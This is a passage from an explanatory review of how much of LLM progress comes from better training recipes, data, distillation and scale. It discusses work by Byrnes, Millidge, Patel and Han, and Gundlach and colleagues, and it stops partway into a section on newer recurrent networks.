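Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the published rates agree only by coincidence. Epoch AI reported that the compute needed for training halves every eight months. Amodei's fourfold rate implies a halving every six months, and a study of prices by Gundlach and colleagues gives about seven and a half. But the price study measures the cost of running models, while the other two rates concern training. A company can make a model cheaper to run by spending more on training, so a drop in running costs doesn't mean that training has become more efficient.

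Byrnes's main objection to Amodei's figure is that it may count hardware use twice. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60% of their maximum speed and then doubles their number. Moving data among more chips lowers the rate to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%, a 1.5-fold improvement. Multiplying this by the doubling in chips would give a threefold gain, but the company can perform only twice as many operations as before. A new chip that handles less precise numbers efficiently raises the same problem, because someone could credit the saving to both the chip and the software that uses it.

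When researchers define training compute as the number of operations performed, better use of chips counts as scale. Published figures suggest that engineering to improve chip utilization has mostly offset the difficulty of running larger clusters. A commenter on Byrnes's essay listed utilization rates for large training runs from 2019 to 2025, all between 30% and 55%. Utilization also cannot exceed 100%, so improving it cannot produce exponential gains indefinitely.

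Byrnes estimates that improvements in architecture, optimizers and similar parts of the learning algorithm have contributed less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year. This estimate excludes the transformer itself and the 2022 correction of its training settings. Byrnes takes Amodei to imply a factor of at least 3,000 over seven years and finds no way to reach that figure without double counting.

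This reading may be unfair to Amodei, who gave fourfold as the rate for 2025 and thought the rate had risen since 2020. Amodei said that the earlier rate of 1.68 left out hardware and efficiency, but did not make clear whether the fourfold rate includes them. Byrnes, who has no experience training language models, shows how a figure measured in dollars could mix hardware with recipes, but cannot show what Amodei counted. This objection does not apply to the sixfold estimate from the Rosetta Stone study, which compares numbers of operations.

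### The cost of matching GPT-2

The open-source project nanochat is a case small enough to break down. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 Google TPU v3 units for 168 hours, for about $43,000. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, reported in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* that a nanochat model had beaten GPT-2's average score on 22 tests after three hours of training on eight Nvidia H100 chips. That run cost $73, about 600 times less, so the cost fell by a factor of 2.5 a year.

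Karpathy credits better hardware, software, algorithms and data without giving each a share. Byrnes proposed a rough split:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Share, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Optimizations that run the same operations faster | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Better data | 8 | 33% |

The hardware factor comes from Epoch AI's finding that computing power per dollar rises by 30% a year. Byrnes chose plausible values for the other three factors to make the product match the required total, so the calculation can show only that the explanation is possible.

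Of the four sources, only better algorithms and better data reduce the number of operations needed. Together they reduce it by a factor of 40, or about 1.7 per year. METR cites two analyses of the NanoGPT speedrun, by Whitfill and Gundlach, that also put the yearly gain since 2019 at 1.6 to 1.7, measured in operations. This agreement gives some support to Byrnes's split, although the speedrun measures loss and nanochat measures test scores.

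Byrnes's factor of 2.5 for optimizations is less certain. Whitfill estimated that training to the speedrun's target had become 707 times faster on fixed hardware since 2019. A yearly gain of 1.6 to 1.7 times accounts for a factor of only about 27 to 41, which leaves a factor of roughly 20 for running operations faster. Part of the difference between 20 and 2.5 arises because Whitfill includes the gain from less precise arithmetic, which modern chips support, while Byrnes might assign some of that gain to hardware.

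A later change gives more direct evidence about data. In March 2026, nanochat's contributors switched to a different training dataset, and the time needed to match GPT-2's score fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02, according to the leaderboard in *nanochat*'s documentation. That one change made training 1.37 times faster, although the earlier run beat GPT-2's score by a slightly larger margin. Training now costs about $48, 900 times less than in 2019.

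A recipe gain of 1.7 times a year is far below the fourfold and sixfold rates for leading models. nanochat covers only pretraining, with a run of about 4 × 10^19 operations, thousands of times smaller than GPT-3's. It therefore leaves out gains from post-training and any that appear only at larger scale. Like the catch-up estimates, it measures the cost of reaching a level of performance that others had already reached.

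### Distillation as a hidden use of scale

In distillation, developers train a small model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student learns from the text the teacher generates or from the probabilities it assigns to each possible token. The student can reach a given level of performance with far less compute because the teacher's training has already extracted much of what the student needs. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a student of Google's 2018 model BERT, which kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute.

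Counting only the student's training gives a compute-equivalent gain of more than 30. But the student and teacher together took 103% of BERT's compute, so producing a single student saved no compute. The saving grows if many students share one teacher. With twenty students, each would take 3% of BERT's compute for its own training and 5% for its share of the teacher's, a total of 8%, and the gain would be about 12. Text that large models generate for training smaller ones raises the same problem, since the usual estimates leave out the compute that went into the large models.

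Distillation also helps developers catch up more than it helps them move ahead. As Ho notes, if the largest model so far took 10^25 operations to train, distilling it can bring its abilities to a model trained with less compute but will not let a new run of 10^25 operations go beyond them. Whether to include distilled models therefore depends on the question. Scher includes them because a developer trying to catch up can use whatever models exist. An estimate of how much recipes contributed to progress would have to add the teacher's compute, or it would attribute gains from a large training run to the recipe.

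Byrnes believes that distillation explains most of the fall in the cost of running models. One commenter replied that distillation should give a single improvement when developers first adopt it, after which small models would improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes answered that better teachers keep lowering the cost of reaching a given level of performance. For example, a 40-billion-parameter student with a strong teacher might match an older 100-billion-parameter student with a weaker one. If so, larger training runs help make models cheaper, even though the savings appear to come from efficiency.

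It is uncertain how much distillation inflates the estimates for training. Ho and colleagues left known distilled models out of their main analysis, and including them lowered the yearly gain only from sixfold to fivefold. But companies often don't disclose distillation, and Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI distilled its reasoning model o3 in part from GPT-4.5. Distillation cannot explain every efficient model, since Amodei stated that Anthropic did not use a larger or more expensive model to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

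These comparisons also leave out the compute used for research. DeepSeek's $6 million paid for one training run, while the company reportedly owned 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips worth about $1 billion. Amodei wrote that DeepSeek and its American competitors use the extra chips to develop the ideas behind their models, and sometimes for larger or failed runs. The chips serve many projects over several years, so their full price is not the cost of DeepSeek-V3's recipe. But if finding a recipe took many large experiments, the low cost of the final run understates how much computing power the improvement required.

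## The view that better data accounts for most recipe gains

Some researchers who credit recipes with much of the progress think most of the gain came from better training data and far less from architectures and optimizers. Beren Millidge argued in August 2025 that data accounts for most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress.

### Millidge's reasons

Millidge argues from experience in the field and offers no measurements. Millidge believes few algorithmic changes of the preceding three years had a large effect. The main ones were reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and mid-training, an extra stage of training on carefully chosen text between pretraining and post-training. Both depend heavily on their data. Millidge thinks better data had far more effect than smaller changes such as the Muon optimizer.

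Millidge, for example, compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2. Their architectures and training methods are almost the same, but Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble benchmark tests. However, Qwen3 was trained on more tokens, which takes more compute, so some of its advantage is due to scale.

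Millidge also points to spending on data. The data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion, and as far as Millidge could tell, most of it came from large AI companies. The money pays for experts to write questions and worked answers, and for copies of websites and other software in which models can practise. This spending shows how much developers value such data, but not how much training compute the data saves.

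Millidge compares the result to the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores over the twentieth century. Models improve on what the tests measure because developers train them on similar material. Llama 2 might still know more than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. If so, part of the gain from data is narrower than the scores suggest.

In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho largely accepts the argument. Ho notes that models kept improving over the previous year although training compute grew little, and that better data explains this more easily than recipe changes whose benefits depend on scale. But some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress, so Ho is not convinced that data can account for all of the progress.

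Comparing released models cannot show whether better data accounts for most recipe gains. A commenter on Steven Byrnes's essay pointed out, in *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, that DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher needed about a tenth as much compute as two 2023 model families, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, to reach the same scores on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. The commenter found no published algorithm that would explain the difference. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books. Better data and undisclosed methods are both possible explanations, because the models differ in both.

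Millidge suggested a cleaner test, which is to train recipes from 2022 and 2025 on data from 2022 and 2025, with compute fixed.

### Why loss cannot rank training corpora

That test needs a fair way to compare models trained on different text. The usual measure, loss on text held out from the model's own corpus, does not work because some text is easier to predict, so each corpus has its own irreducible loss (E in the loss formula). A model trained on a corpus full of repeated menus and legal notices would have a very low loss but perform poorly. For this reason, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study from Apple, rejects training loss as a way to compare datasets.

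Testing every model on the same text makes the losses comparable. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, averaged the loss over three fixed collections: general web pages, educational web pages and synthetic texts. A fixed test text still favours models trained on similar text. For example, adding Wikipedia to the training data lowers loss on Wikipedia. Using several collections reduces this bias but does not remove it.

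Comparing models with different tokenizers requires a further correction because their losses are averaged over different units of text. Suppose one tokenizer averages 4 bytes of text per token and its model has a loss of 2.8, while another averages 5 bytes and its model has a loss of 3.3. Dividing each loss by the natural logarithm of 2 and by the bytes per token gives 1.01 bits per byte for the first model and 0.95 for the second. The second model predicts the text better despite its higher loss per token.

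Two models with equal loss on the same general text can also do quite differently on tests if they were trained on different data. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, plotted loss on general text against loss on the correct answers to test questions for more than 6,000 training checkpoints. Models with the same training data fell close to a single curve, even when one was a transformer and another a Mamba model, which has a very different architecture. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially.

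This result suggests that estimates based on loss, such as those in the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, could miss some of the data progress that Millidge has in mind. For example, practice questions may raise test scores a lot without making a model much better at predicting Wikipedia. The result doesn't show that architecture contributes little to progress, because a better architecture can reach a given loss with less compute, and a plot of one loss against another leaves out compute.

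### Crossing seven model recipes with seven corpora

In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and co-author Han published a fuller version of the experiment Millidge had proposed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public corpus and one openly published model recipe, meaning everything in the recipe except the data. The model recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Over that period, the recipes changed the optimizer, the learning rate schedule, how the network represents word order, and the normalization steps that keep its internal values in range.

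The corpora ranged from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb draws on the whole web and filters it with a classifier, a small model trained to recognise text likely to improve performance.

Patel and Han trained models with five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 operations. At each budget they varied the model's size, and therefore the number of training tokens, and kept the size with the lowest loss on held-out text from the same corpus. Loss is a fair way to compare these sizes because the corpus stays the same. All runs used GPT-2's tokenizer, the same batch size and the same context length (the amount of text a model can process at once).

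The researchers set the learning rate by trying different values at five combinations of model size and training length, then fitting a formula to the best values. For OLMo-2, they used settings its developers had published.

They compared the finished models by their score on OLMES, an average of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. To calculate a compute-equivalent gain, they found the smallest compute budget with which a newer recipe or corpus matched the score that an older one reached with a given budget.

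| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain over six years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| New corpus | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| New model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both together | about 15 | 1.57 |
| Product of the two separate gains | about 44 | 1.88 |

The first two rows are for a budget of 10^19 operations. Based on these rows, Patel and Han say that data contributed 3.24 times as much as model improvements, which is 12.0 divided by 3.7. But gains in compute multiply, so it is better to divide credit by comparing their logarithms, which makes data's contribution about 1.9 times as large.

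The 1.24 figure for model recipes is close to the roughly 30% a year that Byrnes estimated in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* for changes other than data. Both estimates leave out the benefit of learning to divide compute between model size and data. Patel and Han used the best model size for each compute budget even with the GPT-2 recipe, although OpenAI did not know how to choose that size in 2019.

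### Why the joint gain is smaller than the product

If the two improvements multiplied in full, the joint gain would be 44, but the measured gain is only about 15. Random variation probably doesn't explain all of this difference. The researchers' range for the joint yearly gain, one standard deviation either way, corresponds to a gain of 11 to 20 over six years, and even the low ends of the two separate ranges multiply to 26. However, the researchers warn that the uncertainty for model recipes is larger than their range indicates.

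The shortfall seems to conflict with another of their results. They trained all 49 combinations of model recipe and corpus with 3.16 × 10^18 operations, then predicted each score by adding one effect for the model recipe and one for the corpus. This sum explained 88% of the variance in the scores, so they concluded that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent.

Both results can be true because one measures gains in points at a fixed budget and the other measures them in compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new corpus adds 6 points, a new model recipe adds 3, and both together add 9. If every model loses 5.5 points for each tenfold cut in compute, a model trained on the new corpus can match the baseline with about 12 times less compute, one using the new recipe with 3.5 times less, and one using both with 43 times less, which is the product of the two separate savings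 before rounding.

But if the pair loses 7.7 points for each tenfold cut in compute, it loses its 9 points with only 15 times less compute, even though the scores still add perfectly. A grid at a single budget cannot reveal this because it doesn't measure how steeply each combination improves with compute. If the newest pair has the steeper curve, its advantage would also grow with larger budgets.

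Another explanation is possible because the remaining 12% of the variance includes both random variation and any real interaction between model recipes and corpora. These can't be separated with only one run per combination. The joint gain depends on the two extreme combinations, oldest with oldest and newest with newest, and a sum that fits 49 scores well on average can still be wrong for either one. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they combined changes to the architecture.

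Using the joint gain changes how much credit data gets. If all three figures start from the same 2019 pair, adding the corpus first gives data a factor of 12 and leaves 1.25 for the model recipe. Adding the model recipe first gives the recipe a factor of 3.7 and leaves about 4 for data. Measured in orders of magnitude, data's share is 92% in the first order and 52% in the second, with an average of 72%. Data is the larger factor in both orders, but its share ranges from nearly all of the gain to about half.

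### What the tests and tuning can hide

Some kinds of data raise OLMES scores more than others. The Pile is a newer corpus than OpenWebText but gave much worse scores. It combines 22 sources, including medical papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions, which probably help little with everyday multiple-choice questions in English. The two corpora might have ranked the other way on a programming test. Patel and Han expect tests of coding or problem solving to give very different numbers.

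The Apple study shows that the gain from data can vary widely between tests. Its researchers trained more than 500 models and selected web pages that resembled the training questions of ten standard tests. Selecting pages this way reduced the compute needed by a factor of 4.7 on average, compared with unfiltered data. The factor was 10.4 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but only 1.8 on WinoGrande, a test of identifying what an ambiguous pronoun refers to.

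A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the selected pages scored 66.5 on the ten target tests, while a model trained on a strong general-purpose corpus scored 64.8. On 39 other tests, the first model scored lower, at 44.2 against 46.3. This supports Millidge's comparison with the Flynn effect, since the selected data raised scores on the tests it was chosen for and slightly lowered them on others.

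Easy tests can hide differences between architectures too. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, compared transformers with linear models, which compress earlier text into a fixed amount of memory. The linear models matched or beat transformers on standard tests, so the two designs would look equal on a score like OLMES. But the linear models did worse at finding a person's birth year in a short passage once it contained 500 unrelated tokens.

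Another weakness is that Patel and Han adjusted the learning rate for each model recipe but not for each corpus, so their ranking of similar corpora could change with better tuning. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of the same corpus, one with stricter removal of duplicates. The looser version produced the better model at one learning rate, and the stricter version did at a slightly higher one. The factor of 12 between the oldest and newest corpora is much harder to explain by tuning.

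The experiment's 2020s corpora are also mostly different selections from the same web archive. They include none of the purpose-made synthetic data, answers written by hired experts or practice environments that Millidge emphasises for recent models. The experiment therefore supports the claim that data improved faster than model recipes in pretraining, but it doesn't test Millidge's explanation for the latest gains.

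### Corpus comparisons with larger models

Earlier work had shown large effects from data in bigger training runs. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) fixed the training recipe and varied only the corpus, which researchers could select from a pool of 240 trillion tokens of web text. The group ran 416 experiments with models of 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The largest runs used about 1.1 × 10^22 operations, a thousand times the largest budget in Patel and Han's experiment.

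The best method was a simple classifier that kept the 10% of pages most similar to question-and-answer text. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 280 billion tokens from the resulting corpus, DCLM-Baseline, scored 50.8% on the multiple-choice test MMLU. A model trained with the same recipe on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus filtered for educational value, scored 37.3%. Li and colleagues also deleted text matching MMLU questions and answer options from DCLM-Baseline and trained again. The score did not fall, so leaked questions are unlikely to explain the result.

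The model trained on DCLM-Baseline also beat Llama 2 7B by five points with about a seventh of the compute. That comparison is less controlled because Meta trained Llama 2 with its own recipe. Li and colleagues note that their models were weaker at code and mathematics.

Improvements to data can also interact. Adding Wikipedia, books, code and other selected sources raised the average score by 2.2 points for C4, an older web corpus, but lowered it by 1.2 points for DCLM-Baseline. A source that improves a poor corpus may displace better text in a good one.

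The rankings mostly held as models grew. Across ten ways of selecting data, scores for models with 412 million parameters correlated at 0.84 with scores for models with 6.9 billion, rising to 0.98 when the smaller models had 2.8 billion. *DataDecide* (2025) extended this kind of comparison to 25 corpora and 14 model sizes of up to 1 billion parameters, because released models differ in too many ways at once. Stable rankings make small experiments useful for choosing a corpus, but they don't show that a corpus's advantage stays the same size as models grow.

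Results from 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens allow a rough comparison between data and architecture. Allen-Zhu cites Nvidia experiments in which models trained on its Nemotron-CC corpus scored 3 points higher than those trained on DCLM and 7 points higher than those trained on FineWeb-Edu, averaged over ten tests. Allen-Zhu's own runs kept Nemotron-CC fixed and added Canon layers, which pass information directly between neighbouring tokens. The layers raised the average over 13 tests by 0.8 points and matched the older design's best MMLU score with about 30% fewer tokens, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.4.

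The choice of corpus mattered more than adding Canon layers to the architecture, but careful tuning mattered almost as much as the corpus. Allen-Zhu's standard transformer, without Canon layers, scored 2.5 points higher than Nvidia's on the same data and budget, a gap nearly as large as Nemotron-CC's advantage over DCLM. Nemotron-CC also contains text that language models rewrote, so some of its benefit came from compute that other developers used to train those models.

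### How the balance changes with scale

Patel and Han expect better data to matter less for larger models. A small model can waste its limited capacity on poor text, while a large model can learn from the useful parts of a messy corpus. Their largest compute budget was about 30,000 times smaller than GPT-3's, enough for a model of roughly 300 million parameters, so the effect of better data could be considerably smaller at GPT-3's scale than in their experiments.

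The Apple study supports their expectation. With 10^20 operations, keeping only the best 3% of the text gave the highest scores, and the researchers projected that keeping 30% would be best with 10^23. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found no clear trend of this kind after accounting for random variation. It suggested that the Apple result relied on extrapolation, although the two studies also selected text differently.

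Mohri and colleagues tested a more extreme possibility, that unfiltered data is best when there is enough compute. They trained models on samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, repeating the text many times until performance stopped improving. On a sample of 670 million tokens, the raw text was the worst choice with little compute, but for models with at least 330 million parameters it eventually gave a lower loss than any of five filtered versions. Even adding documents with their words in random order eventually helped the larger models.

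In these experiments, filtering saved compute, but the saving disappeared once compute was plentiful relative to the amount of text. For the full archive, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens would beat training on a moderately filtered version only at around 10^30 operations, about 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. In the Apple study, filtering helped throughout the range from 10^19 to 10^22 operations.

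Corpus size, by contrast, matters more for larger models. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 300-million-parameter model needs only about 6 billion tokens, so OpenWebText's 9 billion were enough for Patel and Han's runs. A model as large as GPT-3 would have to repeat those tokens many times, so it would benefit from a bigger corpus in a way the small runs could not show. Collecting more text may therefore have become more valuable with scale even if filtering it became less so, at least while there was more text to collect.

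Small experiments also understate the benefit of some model changes. Patel and Han agree with Millidge that model research made large training runs possible, and they consider this its main contribution. For example, better placement of normalization steps may prevent a very large run from failing, even if it does nothing for a small model that trains smoothly anyway. A compute-equivalent gain measured at 10^19 operations does not capture that benefit, so their figure of 3.7 could be far too low for the largest models.

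## The view that recipe gains depend on scale

Researchers who hold this view argue that the same recipe change can help a small model only a little and a large one a great deal. If so, larger training runs make old discoveries more valuable, and compute growth and recipe changes are not separate sources of progress. The main evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues at MIT released in November 2025 and presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They tried to identify the inventions behind the factor of 22,000 that Ho and colleagues had estimated for better recipes, and concluded that two account for most of it.

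### Small gains in small models

Gundlach and colleagues first ran ablations on a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replacing one modern component at a time with an older one. They tried several learning rates and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. This loss is an easy target, equivalent to a choice among about 200 equally likely tokens, and a small transformer reaches it with roughly 10^15 operations.

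| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing a layer's input instead of its output | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer instead of simple gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word order | about 1.4 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU, two functions applied inside each layer | about 1.2 |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Newer learning rate schedules | under 1.05 |

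None of these gains reaches 2. Gundlach and colleagues also noticed that papers proposing a technique tend to report larger gains for it than later papers that include it only as a comparison.

The gains shrink further when the changes are combined. The researchers built a "retro" transformer, close to the 2017 original, by reversing four changes at once: the normalization, the word-order encoding, the SwiGLU function and the schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern version would be about 3.4 times as efficient as the retro one, but the measured figure was only about 1.3. The gain over an LSTM, the recurrent design that preceded the transformer, was also smaller than predicted, at 7.9 instead of 21.7.

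The gain from one component can depend on the others. Adam, for example, makes transformers more efficient, but most of the leading LSTMs used other optimizers, so its value depends on the network it trains. Adding up the gains that separate papers report will therefore usually overstate total progress.

Some improvements were too hard to test in such small models, so the researchers took values from other studies: 2 for networks that use only some of their parameters on each token, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenizers. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives about 76. That is less than 1% of 22,000, even assuming that the gains combine in full.

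### An advantage that grows with compute

The researchers then tested whether the gains were larger in larger models. They trained LSTMs, retro transformers and modern transformers at eight widths, with up to 29 million parameters for the transformers and 11 million for the LSTMs. They used the same web text and tokenizer for all three designs, and tuned the learning rate by the same amount for each. For each design, they fitted a curve to the lowest loss reached at each level of compute.

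The curves for the two transformers were nearly parallel, so the four changes since 2017 saved about the same proportion of compute at every size. Replacing AdamW with simple gradient descent also left the slope almost unchanged. The LSTM's curve was flatter. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a lower target loss.

The scaling law explains why the gap widens. For a model with the best split between parameters and text, the loss is roughly

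L = E + K/C^c

where C and E mean the same as before, and K and c depend on the design. Lowering K alone gives a constant compute-equivalent gain. With a larger exponent, the gain grows in proportion to C^(c₂/c₁ − 1), where c₁ is the old exponent and c₂ the new one. With exponents of 0.070 and 0.094, for example, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the new design's advantage by 2.2. The difference between the exponents looks small, but over seven orders of magnitude it increases the advantage about 250-fold.

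Earlier studies mostly found that design changes had little effect on the scaling exponent. Gundlach and colleagues cite comparisons of recurrent networks, optimizers and translation models that showed little difference in exponent. They also cite an exception, a study of speech models in which transformers had a steeper curve than LSTMs. Changes in the exponent therefore seem unusual, and the best candidate is the replacement of LSTMs with transformers.

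### Extrapolating to the compute of 2023

By 2023, the trend in leading training runs had reached about 1.3 × 10^22 operations. Gundlach and colleagues extended their fitted curves to that level and combined three factors.

| Step | Gain at 2023 compute | Share, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with the model sizes Kaplan and colleagues recommended | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and training text, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended | 3.7 | 16% |
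| All other changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The first factor is an extrapolation from the small runs. The researchers calculated the second from the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, by comparing the loss under the two ways of dividing compute. This second factor also depends on scale, because the older rule put too much of any extra compute into parameters, and that error had a larger effect as budgets grew. The third factor is roughly what results from combining the published value of 2 for partly active networks with the 1.3 for the four transformer changes. The researchers don't treat either value as growing with compute.

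The first two steps together account for 88% of the total in orders of magnitude. The total is about 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000. It leaves out gains from better data and tokenizers, which could explain much of the difference.

The abstract on the ICML website still gives the total from the first version of the paper, 6,930. The revision roughly halved it by lowering the LSTM-to-transformer factor from 725 to 352 and left the other two factors unchanged. The gaps measured in the small runs rose from 6.3 and 26 to 7.9 and 29, which suggests that the halving came from a slightly smaller difference between the fitted slopes. The share of the gain that depends on scale barely changed because it was already close to 90%.

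The 88% is the share of progress due to two inventions whose benefits grow with compute, not the share due to compute itself. One of the inventions was already useful in tiny models. At 10^15 operations, the modern transformer's measured advantage of 7.9 multiplied by the assumed factor of 2 for partly active networks gives about 16, which is a third of the 2023 gain in orders of magnitude. The other two-thirds appeared as compute grew and required both the inventions and the compute, like the 12 shared points in the earlier example of four models.

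Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes a similar separation by holding compute fixed. Starting from the 21,400-fold efficiency gain by 2025 reported in the paper's first version, it calculates that the same inventions would have produced only a 155-fold gain if training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Almost all of this slower progress comes from replacing the LSTM, so without that step the doubling time would be much longer.

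### How one discovery can look like steady progress

If the gain from a recipe change grows with compute, a yearly rate of efficiency progress can also reflect larger training runs rather than new discoveries. Steven Byrnes gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, in which developers switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then change nothing except to train larger models every year until 2025. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times greater at the 2025 scale than at the 2018 scale, efficiency measured against the LSTM rises by about 39% a year for seven years, even though nobody discovers anything new in that time.

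Gundlach and colleagues get 63% yearly growth when they compare ever larger transformers with LSTMs. That growth arises in the same way, with compute increasing 4.2-fold a year, the rate seen in leading models. The next table compares this growth, starting from a hypothetical 1,000-fold advantage over the LSTM, with the constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers.

| Year | Compute, relative to the first year | Advantage over an LSTM | Advantage over an ordinary transformer |
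|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 1,630 | 2 |
| 3 | 18 | 2,660 | 2 |
| 4 | 74 | 4,330 | 2 |
| 5 | 311 | 7,060 | 2 |

Both columns are correct. The third shows how much compute a developer who still used LSTMs would need, and the fourth shows how much today's developers have gained over the method they would otherwise use. Someone who wants to know whether researchers are still finding better recipes needs a recent reference point, because the gain measured from an old one keeps growing as long as compute increases.

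The historical regression by Ho and colleagues was open to this error, because its main version assumes a fixed yearly rate of improvement and the same exponents for all models. Later models were both larger and more often transformers, so if transformers have a steeper curve, the fit must attribute their extra advantage at large scale to the passage of time. A single change in 2017 would then appear as an improvement in every later year.

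The fixed rate also leaves out differences between developers. A university group that trains models with 10^18 operations gained far less from the same inventions than a company training at the frontier. The group may also have been unable to recognize their importance, since an invention worth a factor of 8 in a tiny model is hard to distinguish from an ordinary one that suits small models. Gains can also shrink with scale. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many techniques look good in small experiments but disappointing in large ones.

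### Weaknesses in the extrapolation

The factor of 352 is extrapolated from experiments on very small models. The largest transformer had about one six-thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, and the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, so the LSTM curve has to be extended by about five orders of magnitude to reach 2023 compute. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho called this "heroically extrapolating" and pointed out that the dependence on scale might itself change with scale. Ho finds the argument plausible but not decisive. Ho also understands from Gundlach that limited compute kept the experiments small.

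Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total depends on the fitted exponents. Changing the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860, and a second version of the test gives 17 to 2.16 million. The ranges are this wide because a small change in the gap has a large effect over many orders of magnitude of compute. With the earlier exponents, 0.070 and 0.094, the transformer's advantage grows about 250-fold over seven orders of magnitude. Narrowing the gap by a quarter cuts that growth to about 45-fold, and widening it by a quarter raises it to about 1,900-fold. The exact total is therefore not very informative. The finding that the LSTM falls further behind as compute grows is much safer, because it is visible in the runs themselves.

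An estimate at a scale between the small runs and the frontier provides a partial check. Gundlach and colleagues cite Sanderson and colleagues' estimate that the transformer had a 20- to 50-fold advantage over the LSTM at around 10^19 operations. In the first version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated an advantage of about 91-fold at the 2017 frontier, which they described as slightly larger than earlier estimates. The two estimates agree in direction, but the extrapolated advantage may grow too fast with scale.

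The LSTM's slope also depends on how well the researchers trained it. They took most of its settings from a careful 2017 study of models with about 10 million parameters, but turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network to stop it memorizing a small dataset. Dropout had raised the loss of a 3.3-million-parameter LSTM from 5.9 to 6.5. Other settings could still be raising the LSTM's loss. It had a single layer at every size, and the training procedure traced errors back through only 32 tokens at a time, although the passages were 128 tokens long. If either choice hurts larger LSTMs more than smaller ones, that choice explains some of the difference in slope.

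The researchers accept that they might have missed "golden" settings that would shrink the gap. They found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, while the field spent years working out how to scale transformers. Good settings have been missed before. Researchers long believed that simple gradient descent was much worse than Adam for transformers, until later work nearly closed that gap by using very small batches and high momentum. On the other hand, the 128-token passages may have favored the LSTM, since Kaplan and colleagues had traced much of the transformer's advantage to its better use of long contexts.

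The study includes no experiments on data. It uses a factor of 3 from the literature, on the grounds that most common web corpora are within that range of one another, and leaves this factor out of the main total. But in much of the theory of scaling laws, the exponent depends mainly on the data. A better corpus might therefore produce a gain that grows with compute or, as the filtering experiments in the previous section suggest, one that shrinks. The study also omits post-training. Forethought thinks it likely that reinforcement learning on checkable problems works better in larger models, because a model has to solve some problems before training can reward it, but finds no conclusive evidence.

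Byrnes noticed that Gundlach and colleagues had also omitted the methods that made long contexts practical, such as more efficient forms of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens. These methods should account for some of the historical gain, and could help explain why the revised total is below the historical estimate of 22,000. Even an exact match would not have been strong confirmation, because the interval around that estimate runs from a few hundred to many millions.

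### Newer recurrent networks

If the LSTM fell behind because it was recurrent, meaning it reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of fixed size, then any recurrent design should fall behind as compute grows. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) tested a modern recurrent design, the xLSTM. It is a redesigned LSTM that can process all the tokens of a passage in parallel during training, and it alternates recurrent layers with the kind of feedforward layers that transformers use.

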